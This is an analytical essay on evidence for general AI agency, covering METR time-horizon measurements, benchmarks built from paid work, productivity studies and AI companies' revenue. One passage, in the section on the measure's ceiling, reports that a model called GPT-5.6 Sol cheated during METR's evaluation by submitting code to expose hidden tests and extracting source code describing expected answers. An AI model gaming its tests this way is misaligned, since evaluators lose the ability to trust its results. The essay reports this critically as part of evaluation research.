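On OSWorld 2.0, agents completed fewer tasks as the tasks got longer. METR, the evaluation organisation that produced the GPT-4 agent scores Aschenbrenner cited, used the same pattern to build a measure of progress called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent, where length is the time a skilled human would take. Time horizons matter for general agency because a model must keep track of its goal and recover from its own mistakes to finish a long task.

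A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long it can run unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also doesn't count a long list of short jobs as one long task. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share them. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system in which each repair exposes another fault.

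### How METR measures a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single steps that take a programmer one to 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 97 took from one minute to 30 hours, and seven were eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. One nine-minute task was to fix the input files for a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task was to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster.

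METR first hired professionals in software, machine learning and security, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them on the tasks. It recorded more than 800 attempts, lasting 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took when they succeeded. They succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the tasks of a minute or more, so many of these are hard for humans too. METR's researchers estimated the times for 21 tasks that had no human data.

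Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times. METR counted every attempt as a success or a failure, and where a task had a graded score it set the pass mark at human performance. Finally, it fitted a logistic curve to each model's results:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the task's human time, h is the model's 50 percent horizon and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50 percent.

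The 80 percent horizon follows from the same curve. A probability of 80 percent means odds of 4 to 1, so the expression inside σ must equal ln 4:

β(log₂ h − log₂ t) = ln 4, so t = h × 2^(−ln 4/β)

On the original tasks, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes. The first is 10.7 times the second, or 3.42 doublings. Dividing ln 4 (1.386) by 3.42 gives a β of about 0.4, so each doubling of a task's length cuts the model's odds of success by about a third.

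| Human time for the task | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 85% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

This curve is flat, since the model fails a fifth of the half-hour tasks but should complete a third of those that take two working days. Among the models Kwa and colleagues tested, the 50 percent horizon was four to six times as long as the 80 percent horizon, which corresponds to a β between about 0.5 and 0.7. Opus 4.5's long 50 percent horizon therefore came more from occasional success on hard tasks than from reliable success on moderate ones.

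Extending the same curve to 99 percent reliability gives a horizon of about seven seconds, but that estimate is not reliable. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon. It would need many more very short tasks to measure one, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

Success rates on individual tasks can also be far from the 50 percent average. On tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so trying again helps only with the last group. An employer who wanted to hand over all such work would still need someone to do the tasks the model never completes.

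### From four minutes to at least 16 hours

METR replaced its task suite in January 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models that already had estimates, and most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that stops a fitted curve from following noise too closely. The correction lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20 percent.

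The table lists the three sets of figures separately. Most of the corrected figures come from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | New suite, corrected |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | New suite, corrected |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes | Original suite |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | Original suite |
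| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | New suite, before correction |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours | New suite, corrected |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | Original suite |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | New suite, before correction |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | About 6 hours | New suite, corrected |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | New suite, corrected |
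| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | New suite, corrected |

METR's estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by more than half when METR changed the tasks. Anyone who compares an old estimate for one model with a new estimate for another may mistake the effect of changing the tasks for progress.

Kwa and colleagues also looked at how models failed, which is more direct evidence about agency than the totals. In 31 failed attempts by a late-2023 version of GPT-4, the most common fault was repeating an action that had already failed, which happened 12 times. It happened only twice in 32 failures by o1, a newer model that was better at changing its plan. But o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, twice as many as GPT-4, though it was failing on harder tasks.

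### Seven months, four months or 89 days?

Forecasters quote three different doubling times for the horizon, and the gaps between them come mainly from the period each one covers.

The seven-month figure comes from Kwa and colleagues, who fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon for models released from 2019 to early 2025. The horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The trend starts with GPT-2, whose horizon was two seconds.

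The four-month figure describes the faster growth since 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) already mentioned it as a possibility, and Wiblin gives it as the pace since mid-2024. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports that Kokotajlo has lowered his estimate from five and a half months to four, and Lifland from five and a half to four and a half.

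The 89-day doubling time comes from METR's January release and covers only models released since 2024, measured on the new suite. In the same data, the doubling time was 131 days for models since 2023 and 196 days for models since 2019. So the new suite hardly changed the long-run trend, and most of the difference between 207 and 89 days comes from leaving out the older models.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Time to go from 16 hours to a working month (167 hours) |
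|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 3.4 times | 23 months |
| 131 days | 6.9 times | 15 months |
| 4 months | 8 times | 14 months |
| 89 days | 17 times | 10 months |

METR published the 89-day doubling time before its March correction, but the correction changes the estimate only slightly. At that pace, a horizon doubles about eight times in two years. Lowering the final horizon by 20 percent removes about a third of one doubling, which would lengthen the doubling time to about 93 days. The small number of recent models is a bigger concern, because one unusually good release at the end of a short series can change the estimate a lot. About four months is a reasonable working figure for software tasks, with 89 days as a plausible fast case.

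The growth trend is more reliable than any single horizon. If METR happened to choose tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon would be too long, but the rate of growth would be about right. It is unclear whether the faster growth extends beyond software. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration in three measures of capability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics.

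### Why the measure reached its ceiling

To estimate a model's 50 percent horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. By early 2026, the best models were completing some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and few tasks were longer than 16 hours. METR therefore had many results for tasks shorter than these models' horizons but very few for longer ones.

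The estimate is then extremely sensitive to the slope, β. Suppose a model completes 80 percent of eight-hour tasks and the test has no tasks longer than that. If β is 0.7, the formula gives a 50 percent horizon of 32 hours. If β is 0.4, the same eight-hour results give a horizon of 88 hours.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the length of task Claude Opus 4.6 can complete. At one doubling every four months, that interval covers more than a year of progress. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that researchers had often guessed how long the longest tasks take humans instead of measuring it. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

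The 80 percent horizon is more reliable because it falls at shorter task lengths, where METR has more tasks. It was about four hours for Mythos Preview, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Deciding what counts as a success is still a problem.

METR (2026) found cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task forbids, when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Sol's intermediate submissions sometimes contained code designed to reveal the hidden tests, and in one task it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours when METR treated those attempts most strictly and more than 270 hours when it treated them most leniently, a difference of about four and a half doublings.

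The cheating makes the horizon nearly useless as a measure of whether Sol can do the assigned work. It is not evidence that Sol lacks agency, because finding a flaw in a test takes some initiative. METR also thinks the instructions in its harness can affect how often models cheat, so Sol's rate could change under different instructions.

### METR's results since September 2026

METR has since moved towards harder, messier tasks. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, it used five difficult tasks to judge whether the model would greatly speed up Anthropic's research. One was a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another used a collection of rated conceptual arguments, where a program cannot check an answer by running it. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

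A larger update came on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, presented new evidence from public models and said in the full title that the capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that METR added tasks far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, and that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

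The results on judgement were much worse. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The staff may have had high standards because they were judging work in their own specialty, but that doesn't easily explain why they found no useful designs at all. Forecasters should treat the software trend and these results as evidence about different abilities.

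### Are the tasks too tidy?

Erdil criticizes tests of AI research for relying on compact tasks with clear scores, and the same criticism applies to most of METR's suite. On a real project, someone also has to find out what the client wants, negotiate with colleagues and decide whether the work is good enough.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He relies partly on the METR paper's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. The tasks involve no other people or agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes. He also objects that METR took its human completion times from a small, unrepresentative group.

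Kwa and colleagues at METR had tested part of this objection by scoring their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as novelty, limited resources or surroundings that change during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but their performance improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messier half. If messy work required a missing ability that developers were not improving, scores on that half should have fallen further behind.

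This is good evidence against the strongest form of Witkin's claim, but even the messiest tasks were only mildly messy. A computer graded every task, so no score depended on an employer's opinion of the work. In later work, METR found that agents' success dropped substantially when reviewers judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. Kwa and colleagues say that progress could be meaningfully slower on the range of tasks needed to automate software engineering.

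The evidence from other kinds of work is mixed. METR found similar exponential trends in fields including self-driving and computer use, but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Kwa and colleagues also found a doubling time of about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, roughly half the 143 days they found for 2024 models on their own tasks. Since models had seen some SWE-bench fixes in training, that faster trend deserves less weight than it seemed to at publication.

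A horizon can also change greatly depending on whose work is timed. When METR timed people on some repairs to its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The models succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the maintainers' times would. A company deciding whether to replace an experienced employee should therefore expect a much shorter horizon than the published one. Newcomers are the right comparison for general agency, though, because it concerns how well someone copes in an unfamiliar setting.

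The gap is already visible in real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents at the company completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October.

### How long a horizon would be long enough?

A model's time horizon, however long, does not show that it can do every remote job. A model with an eight-hour horizon fails half the eight-hour tasks in the suite, and METR gives three other reasons why it could not replace all workers: the model is compared with newcomers, the tasks are mostly about software, and most jobs depend on other people and on results that no program can score. These reasons would still apply to a model with a one-year horizon.

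Forecasters need a threshold to turn the trend into a date, and their choices differ widely. Kwa and colleagues used a working month as the point at which AI might automate many software tasks. Kokotajlo used to require an 80 percent horizon of three years for an Automated Coder, an AI that a company would keep over all its human software engineers. In April 2026 he cut this to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, not because of any measurement of how much planning a software company's work requires. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

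In a 2025 forum debate, one participant set out a more careful test in advance. It would use tasks that resemble real software jobs as closely as possible and take a good engineer eight hours without prior knowledge of the problem. If AGI was coming soon, he expected AI to complete 70 percent of such tasks within three to five years. If AI fell short of that, he would lengthen his timeline.

The proposal also included a rule for how far to lengthen his AGI timeline. He guessed that AI might seem close to transforming the world at a horizon of about 64 hours. If models fell well short of the eight-hour test, he would use the trend to estimate how many years they needed to reach 64 hours, then triple that to get his new median for AGI. At the time, he put the horizon on realistic tasks at between 30 minutes and an hour. Going from 30 minutes to 64 hours takes seven doublings, or 2.3 years at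 four months each. Tripling that gives about seven years, which matched his median.

The factor of three is a guess, but the rule improves on most forecasts by committing its author to a particular change after a particular failure. On METR's tasks, AI nearly passed the eight-hour test within about a year. Claude Mythos Preview has a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours and an 80 percent horizon of four, which give a β of 0.69 and a 67 percent chance of completing an eight-hour task. But METR's tasks are cleaner than the ones he specified, so this does not settle whether AI has passed his test.

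### What faster-than-exponential growth would change

The choice of threshold matters much less if the doublings get faster. Mythos Preview's 80 percent horizon is four hours. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours from there takes nine doublings, and reaching three years takes about ten and a half. Suppose the next doubling takes four months. In the faster case, each doubling after that takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

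| 80% horizon | Constant four-month doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 36 months | 24 months |
| 3 years | 42 months | 27 months |
| 100 years | 62 months | 32 months |

In the faster case, all the doublings together would take no more than 40 months (4/0.1), so the horizon would grow without limit within that time. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder is mid-2028, about 27 months after METR measured Mythos Preview. To reach his one-year threshold by then, the horizon would have to double about every three months on average, faster than the four months he estimates for the present. His forecast therefore makes sense only if he expects the trend to speed up.

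Suppose an AI agent has a fixed chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of work. If that chance is 1 percent, its 50 percent horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, is 69 hours. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, so if the rate halves at regular intervals, the horizon grows exponentially. But a competent person usually notices and repairs mistakes, which is why someone who can run a one-year project can often run a two-year one. If AI acquired this ability in general, which is closely connected to agency, few of its mistakes would be fatal and its horizon could rise very steeply.

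Real results don't fit the fixed-chance model well. It predicts an 80 percent horizon about a third as long as the 50 percent horizon, but Opus 4.5's was less than a tenth as long, probably because tasks of the same length differ so much in difficulty for AI. Forecasters should still look for success rates that stop falling as tasks get longer.

The historical data only weakly support continuing acceleration. METR compared an exponential trend with a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a finite date, and the exponential fitted much better for models up to March 2025. Growth has been faster since 2024, but a single change of pace could explain that. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January release, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year and predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, because developers have been rapidly increasing the share of compute they spend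 on reinforcement learning and cannot keep doing so once that share is large.

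## Do test results carry over to paid work?

Most of METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a program that checks the answer. Paid work rarely comes with both. A test might give a model a sales spreadsheet and ask for a one-page summary in a stated format. A manager might ask an employee for "something like last year's report, but shorter". The employee has to find that report, discover that the company records returns in a separate database and ask a colleague which of two conflicting totals is right. If she uses the wrong total, the company may order too much stock. Vague instructions, unfamiliar company systems, the need to consult colleagues and costly errors all make the job harder than the test, even if the finished page looks the same.

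### Tests built from paid projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) comes closest to testing the remote work that Erdil and Besiroglu were asked about. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it mainly by buying past work from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). They collected 550 projects and kept 240, each with the client's brief, the input files and the work the freelancer delivered. One project was to make a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds.

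For each project, three people compare the AI's work with the freelancer's. They decide by majority whether the AI's work is at least as good and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The judges agreed 94.4 percent of the time, but agreement is easy when almost all the AI's work is bad. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI improves.

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) instead draws its tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. One task is to prepare a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment.

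| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 freelance projects | 1,320 tasks, 220 of them public |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours |
| Typical work | Video, 3D models, design, audio | Reports, spreadsheets, slides |
| Judges | Three trained evaluators | Experts in the same occupation, comparing unlabelled work |
| Best score at launch (2025) | 2.5% (Manus) | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
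| Later best score | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) |

Both scores are the share of tasks on which the judges rated the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. On GDPval, judges preferred GPT-5.2 Pro's work in 60 percent of comparisons, called 14 percent a tie and preferred the professional's work in 26 percent.

The highest score on the RLI was only 15.8 percent in July 2026. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 led the November leaderboard, completing 99 of the 240 projects (41.3 percent). Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 21.3 percent and GPT-6 Astra third with 20.8 percent, so the latest large increase comes from one model.

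Better test conditions explain part of the rise in scores since 2025. Agents originally had an hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*). By July they had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent criticised each piece of work before the first one submitted it (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4 percent even with more time and software than the original agents had, so most of the improvement since then probably comes from better models or the critic.

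The models may also have improved more gradually than the sudden rise in RLI scores suggests. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI's performance on text tasks. They found broad, gradual improvement and little sign of abrupt jumps. The RLI counts only finished work that a client would accept, so steady improvement may raise the score very little until many projects pass that threshold at about the same time.

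The Center for AI Safety says the record RLI score is doubling every three months and that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. Scores from the past year fit that rate, but a score of 41 percent can double only once more. The RLI covers just 23 of Upwork's 64 work categories. It leaves out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, where AI may do worse. It also leaves out back-end programming, where AI is unusually strong, so a fuller test could give a higher or lower score.

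### Why a model can match experts on a document and fail a project

GDPval gives the model everything it needs at the start. It excludes tasks that depend on private company software, conversations with other people or knowledge that experts have never written down. Models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context.

Brand and Burnham describe a test called APEX-Agents that restores some of the disorder of real work. Its 480 tasks in banking, consulting and law require the model to find the right files among duplicates and files from unrelated projects. The tasks take experts about two hours, much less than GDPval's, but in February 2026 the best model scored only 30 percent. The clutter may be one reason for the low score, but the designers also revised the tasks to make them harder for models.

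One bad part can also ruin a whole project, just as one missed checkpoint prevents full completion on OSWorld 2.0. Longer projects presumably have more parts, and so more chances to fail, but the Center for AI Safety found that success on the RLI did not fall as human working time rose. The type of work seems to matter more. Models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they struggle to transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. METR's time horizon therefore doesn't carry over to this mixture of jobs.

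Many of the failures involve not checking the result properly. Mazeika and colleagues examined about 400 evaluations from the first round and judged 45.6 percent of the work to be of poor quality and 35.7 percent incomplete. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. In other projects, a house looked different from one view to the next. To notice such faults, an agent has to open the files in the right program and look at them as a client would.

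Models are bad at checking work, even when that is their only job. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, along with a crude 3D model that looked nothing like it.

Better instructions can fix some of this. Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to inspect its files as images before submitting them. The share of agents that did so rose from 15 to 97 percent, and the experts preferred GPT-5's work 5 percentage points more often. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that developers leave some ability unused, though the gain is small compared with the gap on whole projects.

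The failures limit how much a client can save. Suppose the client tries an AI first on every project, spending $150 each time (the budget limit per project for Claude Fable 5 in July), and hires a freelancer if the AI fails. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the average RLI project would cost $522, compared with $633 for a freelancer alone. But the median project would cost more, $267 instead of $200. These figures assume that the AI spends its whole budget and succeeds equally often on cheap and expensive projects, and they leave out the cost of checking its work.

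### More code, but not many more products

Software is a good place to look for effects outside tests because AI is strong at it and companies keep detailed records. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a mid-sized software company that put no limits on its developers' use of AI tools. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests (accepted code changes) per engineer within a year.

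The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. This counts all submitted requests, whether or not the company merged them. The company's own measure, merged requests per engineer, rose to 2.31 times its earlier level.

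These totals include the effects of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain built up with use. Two stricter methods put the average effect at 14 and 18 percent, and neither was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows over time. But developers chose how much to use AI, and those with more code to write may have used it more.

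The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the number of requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that people reviewed fell from 89 percent before the change to 68 percent by the end, while the share that AI tools reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share of changes that the company reversed did not rise, although reversals would not reveal every new fault.

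AI raised output by 44 percent in projects created since 2022 but by only 12 percent in older ones, and the 12 percent gain could be due to chance. Older code may depend more on decisions nobody wrote down, as unfamiliar company systems often do. But the newer projects also used more modern technology, so the age of the code may not be the cause of the difference.

More code also does not always mean more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared how developers' output changed around the time they adopted AI tools with how it changed among similar developers. Commits, or saved changes to code, rose by 40 percent with autocomplete, 140 percent with interactive agents and 180 percent with autonomous agents. Each figure includes the gains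 from earlier tools. Releases of finished software rose by only 30 percent. Across four major app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately but total usage did not.

Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that extra AI work is a poor replacement for missing human work. A standard economic formula shows what this implies if finished output depends equally on coding, C, and human work such as design and review, H:

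output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

This example assumes that coding and human work have equal weight and both start at 1. If coding rises by 180 percent, to 2.8, and human work stays the same, output rises by 24 percent. Even unlimited coding would raise output by only 26 percent. The example shows how a large gain at one stage can lead to a much smaller gain in output.

Flat app usage is weaker evidence about AI's abilities, because people have limited time for apps and a good new one may take users from another.

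### Why earnings have barely moved

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) describes a similar gap across businesses. Among companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40 percent were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. Eight in ten respondents said AI had improved their own productivity. But the share who said it had contributed to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37 percent.

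A yes-or-no question about earnings cannot show whether a company's gain has grown from small to large. The answers are also opinions, not accounting data. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that McKinsey collected its 1,719 responses in May and June 2026, so they provide no evidence about Astra or Fable 5.2. Only 12 percent of respondents reported scaling agents in IT, 10 percent in software engineering and 3 percent in manufacturing. Such limited use would have little effect on earnings even if the agents were excellent.

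### Missing abilities or slow adoption?

The best model still fails 59 percent of the projects on the RLI, where no manager, approval process or old computer system stands in the way. Slow adoption cannot explain these failures, so the model must lack some of the necessary abilities. Clients encounter such failures too. In a survey described in PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index*, 36.6 percent of digital freelancers said clients had asked them to fix or finish AI-produced work. Listings for such repairs on Freelancer.com rose 87 percent between August 2025 and June 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*. This increase is weaker evidence than the RLI failures, because wider use of AI would create more repair work even if its error rate were falling.

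But companies also need time to benefit from the abilities AI has. Even the enthusiastic company in He and colleagues' study took ten months to double its output. Colleagues there already reviewed most human-written code, so review would be a bottleneck even if AI wrote code as well as the company's engineers. The two explanations overlap here, because the company could safely remove much of that bottleneck if AI could review code as reliably as a good engineer.

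Companies that have already reorganised around agents offer the best evidence on whether slow adoption explains the gap between test results and paid work. Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026) reports on interviews that Anthropic's economists conducted at 58 US companies. Companies that had redesigned work around AI, for example by having programmers also plan products and talk to customers, seemed to do best. Six start-ups built around AI estimated that, on average, they would need four times as many employees without it. This is only weak evidence for slow adoption, because all 58 companies were Anthropic's customers, the sample was not representative and the start-ups were guessing about a situation they had never faced. Some companies had also replaced contractors with AI, but mostly for work that was easy to describe precisely, as we would expect if models struggle with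 vague instructions.

For a stronger test, researchers could randomly choose half of the reorganised companies to get each new model as it comes out, and keep the rest on an old one for a year. They would measure the value of the work that customers accepted and paid for, minus the cost of errors, per worker. If slow adoption is the main obstacle, output should keep rising in the companies with the old model as people learn to use it. If missing abilities are the main obstacle, output in those companies should soon level off while the companies with new models pull ahead.

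Random assignment matters because He and colleagues could not separate the effect of better models from the effect of developers' growing experience. Developers were rapidly increasing their use of AI when each major model was released. When the researchers tested a made-up release in August 2025, its apparent effect was as large as those of the real releases.

Suppose a forecaster thinks slow adoption and missing abilities are equally likely to be the main obstacle. She thinks there is a 70 percent chance of continued gains with an old model if the obstacle is slow adoption, and a 20 percent chance if it is missing abilities. Seeing such gains would raise her probability for slow adoption from 50 to 78 percent. She should then treat flat company earnings as very weak evidence against general agency, because earnings could stay flat for years after AI gained the ability.

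## What does AI companies' revenure show about capability?

Most companies cannot yet show higher earnings from AI, but they are paying far more for it than before. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was twelve times its revenue a year earlier. Such growth has some advantages over benchmark scores as evidence of AI capability. Customers choose the tasks, including the vague and untidy ones that test designers leave out. Developers can also raise a model's score by training it on questions that imitate a test, but it is much harder to get people to keep paying for a model that doesn't help them.

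Repeat purchases are especially good evidence of capability, because customers have had time to discover a model's faults. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that customers from a year earlier, including those who had since cut back or left, were together spending about nine times as much by September 2026. Many presumably began with small trials, which makes a large multiple easier to reach.

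Revenue measures how much customers value a product, and products without general agency, such as search engines and spreadsheets, have earned a great deal of money.

### Revenue, run rate and profit

Booked revenue is the value of what a company supplied to its customers over a past period, calculated under accounting rules. It is the most reliable measure of sales but the slowest to show a change. Anthropic booked about $35 billion in the year to September 2026, while its revenue for the last three months of that period, multiplied by four, comes to $68 billion.

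A run rate scales recent revenue up to a year, for example by multiplying one month's revenue by twelve. It shows growth sooner than annual revenue does, but it magnifies anything unusual. If a customer spends an extra $100 million on a single project in one month, the run rate rises by $1.2 billion. According to *Выручка OpenAI оказалась на $20 млрд ниже прежних оценок* (2026), OpenAI announced a run rate of more than $20 billion for 2025, but leaked accounts put its full-year revenue at about $13 billion.

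Annual recurring revenue is the yearly value of subscriptions that a company expects its customers to renew. AI companies use the term loosely, because much of their income depends on how heavily customers use their models. OpenAI's measure adds active subscriptions to recent usage projected over a year, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). That usage may not recur. Anthropic also earns most of its revenue from usage, and many of its customers can cut their spending at any time, according to Muppidi and Hirsch in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*.

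A company's profit can change for reasons unrelated to how useful its product is. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, although revenue rose by 47 percent. The company mainly blamed $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations.

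Anthropic's net loss is even more misleading. It was $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, of which $72.4 billion came from convertible notes (loans that investors can exchange for shares) and similar instruments. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains that these instruments became more valuable as Anthropic's valuation rose, and that accounting rules treat the increase as a loss.

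### What OpenAI and Anthropic have earned

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned sale of shares to the public. US rules require the annual accounts in this filing to be audited, so its figures for 2023 to 2025 are the most reliable available for either Anthropic or OpenAI. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* lists them. The quarterly figures for 2026 are unaudited. OpenAI is still private, so outsiders have to rely on the company's statements, leaks and unnamed sources.

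| Company and measure | Period | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, booked revenue | 2023 | $41 million | Annual accounts |
| Anthropic, booked revenue | 2024 | $386 million | Annual accounts |
| Anthropic, booked revenue | 2025 | $4.59 billion | Annual accounts |
| Anthropic, run rate | February 2026 | $14 billion | Company statement |
| Anthropic, booked revenue | First quarter of 2026 | $4.73 billion | Prospectus, unaudited |
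| Anthropic, run rate | May 2026 | $47 billion | Company statement |
| Anthropic, booked revenue | Second quarter of 2026 | $11.56 billion | Prospectus, unaudited |
| Anthropic, booked revenue | Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | Prospectus, unaudited |
| OpenAI, run rate | 2023 | $2 billion | Company statement |
| OpenAI, run rate | 2024 | $6 billion | Company statement |
| OpenAI, run rate | 2025 | Over $20 billion | Company statement |
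| OpenAI, booked revenue | 2025 | About $13 billion | Leaked accounts |
| OpenAI, booked revenue | Third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | Unnamed source on an investor presentation |
| OpenAI, run rate | End of September 2026 | Close to $50 billion | Statement by its chief financial officer |
| OpenAI, run rate | End of November 2026 | $50 billion | Unnamed sources |

Anthropic's accounts support the run rates it had announced. Before the filing, the share-trading firm Augment warned in *Anthropic's S-1* that companies define run rate differently and sometimes base it on new orders instead of revenue. But Anthropic's second-quarter revenue times four is $46 billion, close to the $47 billion run rate it claimed in May.

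Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 47 percent in the third quarter of 2026, from 132 percent in the first and 144 percent in the second. As possible reasons, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, suggests that users disliked several of Anthropic's models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them, and mentions claims that usage is seasonal. If revenue kept growing by 47 percent a quarter, it would still more than quadruple in a year.

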